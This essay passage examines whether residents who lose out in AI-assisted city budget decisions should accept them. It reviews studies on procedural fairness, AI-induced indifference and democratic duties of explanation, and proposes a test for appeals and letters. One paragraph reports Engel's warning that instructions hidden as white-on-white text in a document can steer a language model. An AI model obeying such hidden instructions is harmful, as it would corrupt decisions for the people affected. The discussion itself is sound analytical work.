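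A hearing can make a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot change the decision, as an experiment that Lind, Kanfer and Earley published in 1990 shows. They gave students a demanding work schedule. Some students had no say in it, while others gave their views on a tentative schedule and then got an easier one. A third group was told that the schedule was final and gave their views anyway, and the schedule stayed the same. According to MacCoun, the third group still rated the procedure as fairer than the students with no say did, though not as fair as those who got an easier schedule did. An AI interviewer could hold thousands of such conversations after a council had already decided.

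Speaking before the decision can mislead people too. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) report in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. If a city asked residents to endorse its process right after a pleasant interview, some of its support would come from people who expected to win.

Esaiasson and colleagues quote MacCoun's warning but dispute its premise. If getting one's way matters far more than any procedure a democratic government can offer, a staged hearing should win little acceptance. MacCoun does have evidence from American litigants with real money at stake, who could accept an arbitrator's award or go to trial. Their choice was more closely linked to how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised effect of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). But this is again evidence for arrow B, the link between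 perceived fairness and acceptance, and doesn't show how many litigants a more impressive hearing would have persuaded to accept the award.

The Swedish results make it unlikely that a council could persuade most losers to accept a decision, but it may need to persuade only a few to stop a petition. If 11 per cent of voters would sign a petition that needs 10 per cent, a letter that satisfied one in ten of those would-be signers would cut support to 9.9 per cent, and the petition would fail.

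Falsely appearing neutral may take even less effort than giving people a hearing. After finding that people often judged bad news as fairer when it came from AI, Chao and Choi warned managers that "the primary risk is not rebellion, but resignation". They advise against using the effect to nudge people into accepting unfair outcomes. They also expect leaders to trust AI as their staff do, and so audit it too little. They suggest, among other remedies, tracking complaints and appeals. But resigned employees don't complain, so a company would also have to check uncontested decisions.

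The right to appeal, which raised perceived legitimacy in Martin and Waldman's surveys, can also give people false comfort. An authority could offer appeals and reject every one. A success rate of zero wouldn't prove bad faith, because the original decisions might all have been correct. Auditors could test the appeals process by submitting appeals against decisions with known errors and counting how many succeeded.

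### Unfair AI and tolerance of unfair people

Resignation may also spread beyond the decision that caused it. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments in which 2,425 people each played two games. In the first game, either an AI system or a human divided money, or time in the last experiment, unfairly, and the participant could only accept. In the second, unrelated game, participants could give up part of their own reward to punish a human who had treated someone else unfairly.

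| Experiment | Participants | Punished the unfair human after unfair treatment by AI | Punished the unfair human after unfair treatment by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b, a year after it | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3, with real consequences | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The differences range from 7 to 13 percentage points, and none is likely to be due to chance. The last three experiments added a fair player to the second game, which may be why so many more people chose to punish. People blamed the AI system less than they blamed a human for the same treatment, and Zhang and colleagues think this weakened their desire to punish injustice afterwards. In *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* (2025), Chiara Longoni, one of the researchers, argues that people need moral outrage to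 recognise wrongdoing and uphold social norms. She wants people to be able to appeal against AI decisions they think are unjust.

The experiments don't show that the AI's unfairness was the cause, because no participant dealt with a fair AI system. Harrell and Traeger (2025) point this out in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, and their own experiment gives a reason to take it seriously. They had 4,171 Americans play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Participants played ten rounds with a computer program, which the researchers had described as either a bot or a human, and then ten rounds with a real person.

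In the first of the two studies, people who thought they had played a bot had about half the odds of cooperating with the new partner, whichever strategy the bot had followed. People also cooperated less with the new partner if their first partner had always betrayed them, whether they thought that first partner was a bot or a human. Unfair treatment and contact with a machine may therefore both affect how people treat one another afterwards.

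Both sets of experiments used short games, and punishing a stranger in a game is very different from challenging a council. Even after unfair treatment by AI, most people in three of the four indifference experiments still paid to punish. But if the effect carries over to politics, eastern residents who don't object to a biased algorithm might also do less about a councillor who breaks the rules. The city could then easily mistake their silence for consent, when it would actually be a sign that they had become less willing to challenge unfairness.

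### Whether losers must be able to know the reasons

On one philosophical view, losers are right to withhold their consent when they have no access to the reasons for a decision, because such a decision cannot bind them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on an argument by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari that a decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if the authority can't connect it to the relevant facts and rules in terms accessible to the people affected. This is a serious problem for systems that learn from past data. Such a system might reject the crossing because the proposal resembles others that went over budget. Residents would learn nothing about the crossing itself from that resemblance. They also can't show that a reason is false or irrelevant if nobody can tell them what it was.

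Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who govern must use their power for the right ends, in the right way, and with the right to use it. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to find out whether the last two conditions hold. Otherwise they can't hold anyone to account, and their authorisation is like consent from someone who doesn't know what she is consenting to.

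Lazar gives the example of a town that lets a computer secretly pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by can't tell whether the constable has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give the constables authority and failed.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) interprets Lazar's duty as one that authorities owe to the community as a whole, not to individuals who want to understand their own results. Lazar himself thinks authorities owe explanations mainly to the community, but also to the people whose freedom a decision limits. In his view, they don't have to explain every decision as long as they could if asked, and an account of the whole system may be enough. A city could therefore meet Lazar's standard by publishing a rule that residents can check, but it might still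 fail the test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* if nobody could connect that rule to the crossing.

The best objection to demanding reasons is that ordinary votes don't provide them. Voters don't have to explain their choices, and the losers of a referendum learn the totals but not why their option was worse. If a fair count can still bind the losers, a decision doesn't always need reasons. Lazar's version of the demand withstands this objection better, because everyone knows the rule of a referendum and can check whether officials followed it. An algorithm that only added up residents' choices by a published rule would meet Lazar's demand for the same reason, but one that judged the projects itself would need more explanation.

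Engel considers the human brain at least as opaque as a language model, but adds that people have thousands of years of experience dealing with human decision-makers and almost none with language models.

### Whether authorisation or good results are enough

Another view is that an AI decision can bind people if a democratic body has authorised the system and can withdraw it. Governments already use machines that give no reasons. Traffic lights replaced police officers at junctions long ago, as Engel notes, and a driver must obey a red light even though it takes no account of her circumstances. On this view, it is enough that elected representatives chose the rule and voters can replace them. German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, requires a statute for any interference with freedom or property, and requires the officials involved to owe their posts, directly or indirectly, to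 parliament. An AI system could meet the first requirement more easily than the second.

A council may have no right to give away some of its powers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* concludes that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI would damage political legitimacy. A council could plausibly let AI do the arithmetic for a budget and still have a duty to choose the budget's aims itself. The power to withdraw the system also does little for the eastern minority if only the western majority can use it.

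A council that votes to "use AI" may also not know what it has authorised. Engel and two colleagues gave four language models versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. When this meant pulling a lever, all four models chose the sacrifice more often than people did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge or giving up a patient who would otherwise survive, Claude seldom chose it, while Gemini, Llama and Mistral did so readily. Telling the models which moral theory to follow changed Gemini's answers considerably and Llama's very little. Newer models may behave differently, but choosing a supplier could still mean choosing a set of values.

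The case for judging AI by its results is strongest when lives are at stake. Suppose a system's choice of road crossings would prevent ten more deaths a year than the council's own choice. If the council ignored the system, the families of those ten people would have a stronger complaint than outvoted residents would have if the council used it. Engel adds that governments often fail to carry out rules that nobody disputes, sometimes in ways that disadvantage particular groups, and that AI could help them do better.

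Lazar argues that competence alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. He says a good enough result can outweigh the objections to unauthorised power, but only if no less objectionable method would achieve something comparable. A city could usually get the same crossings by letting the system advise and the council decide. Residents also disagree about what a good result is. In the town of 100, satisfying the most wishes left forty people with nothing.

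Disliking the result does not justify refusing it on any of these views. The eastern residents would have better grounds if officials had used the system without the council's approval, if nobody could find out which rule it had followed, or if another district had cheated. Engel warns that people can hide instructions to a language model in a document, for example as white text on a white background, which a human reader would miss. If the cycle path had won that way, the council's approval of the system would not give the east a reason to accept the result.

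Engel thinks legitimacy depends on technology, because technology changes both what governments can do and how people see them. But he argues that using AI does not in itself make power legitimate or illegitimate, and concludes that "it depends". That is hard to dispute, but it gives a loser little guidance. Engel also treats legitimacy in practice as largely a matter of perception, and notes that governments could use AI to manage perceptions with personalised messages. If perception were all that mattered, a successful campaign of such messages would make a bad budget legitimate.

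### Testing whether a feature helps losers judge

A city can check whether a feature such as a letter, a hearing or an appeal does more than persuade. The test is whether it raises acceptance of sound decisions more than acceptance of unsound ones. If S is the percentage of losers who accept a sound decision and U the percentage who accept an unsound one, the feature's score is

**(S with the feature − S without it) − (U with the feature − U without it)**

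All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Feature | Accept a sound decision | Accept an unsound decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – |
| Friendly letter | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| General warning that AI can be biased | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Calculation that residents can check | 70% | 30% | 40 |

Only the calculation helps people tell good decisions from bad ones. The friendly letter persuades them without helping them judge, and the general warning makes them equally suspicious of good and bad decisions.

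A feature that scores zero can still do some good. Suppose 1,000 people lose, 800 of them through sound decisions, and the letter leads 160 more people to accept a sound decision and 40 more to accept an unsound one. This does more good than harm if wrongly accepting a decision is less than four times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one. But if only 400 had lost through sound decisions, the letter would lead 80 more people to accept a sound decision and 120 more to accept an unsound one. Its value therefore depends on how many of the decisions are sound, which the losers can't learn from the letter.

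Researchers could run the test by having every participant lose a small amount of real money and giving a random half of them the feature. They would also plant a fault, such as missing votes, in a random half of the decisions. Participants would need a real chance to appeal, and researchers would have to explain the deception and repay them afterwards. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the score would be about nine points, so a smaller study could easily miss a useful feature.

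The Swedish experiment on rival departments and Martin and Waldman's surveys come close to this design, and in both a hearing or an appeal helped more clearly when there was no sign of bias. But the researchers had told people about the possible bias, whereas the eastern residents would not know about missing votes unless the feature helped them find out.

The test also requires a fault that everyone would recognise. It can't show whether need should count for 20 or 34 per cent of a project's score, because neither weight is an error. For disputes like that, researchers could check whether losers know which weight made their project lose, then compare losers who think the weight is right with losers who think it is wrong. An honest explanation should make the first group more willing than the second to accept the budget. If a feature raised acceptance equally in both groups, it would be persuading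 people who still had the same reason to object.
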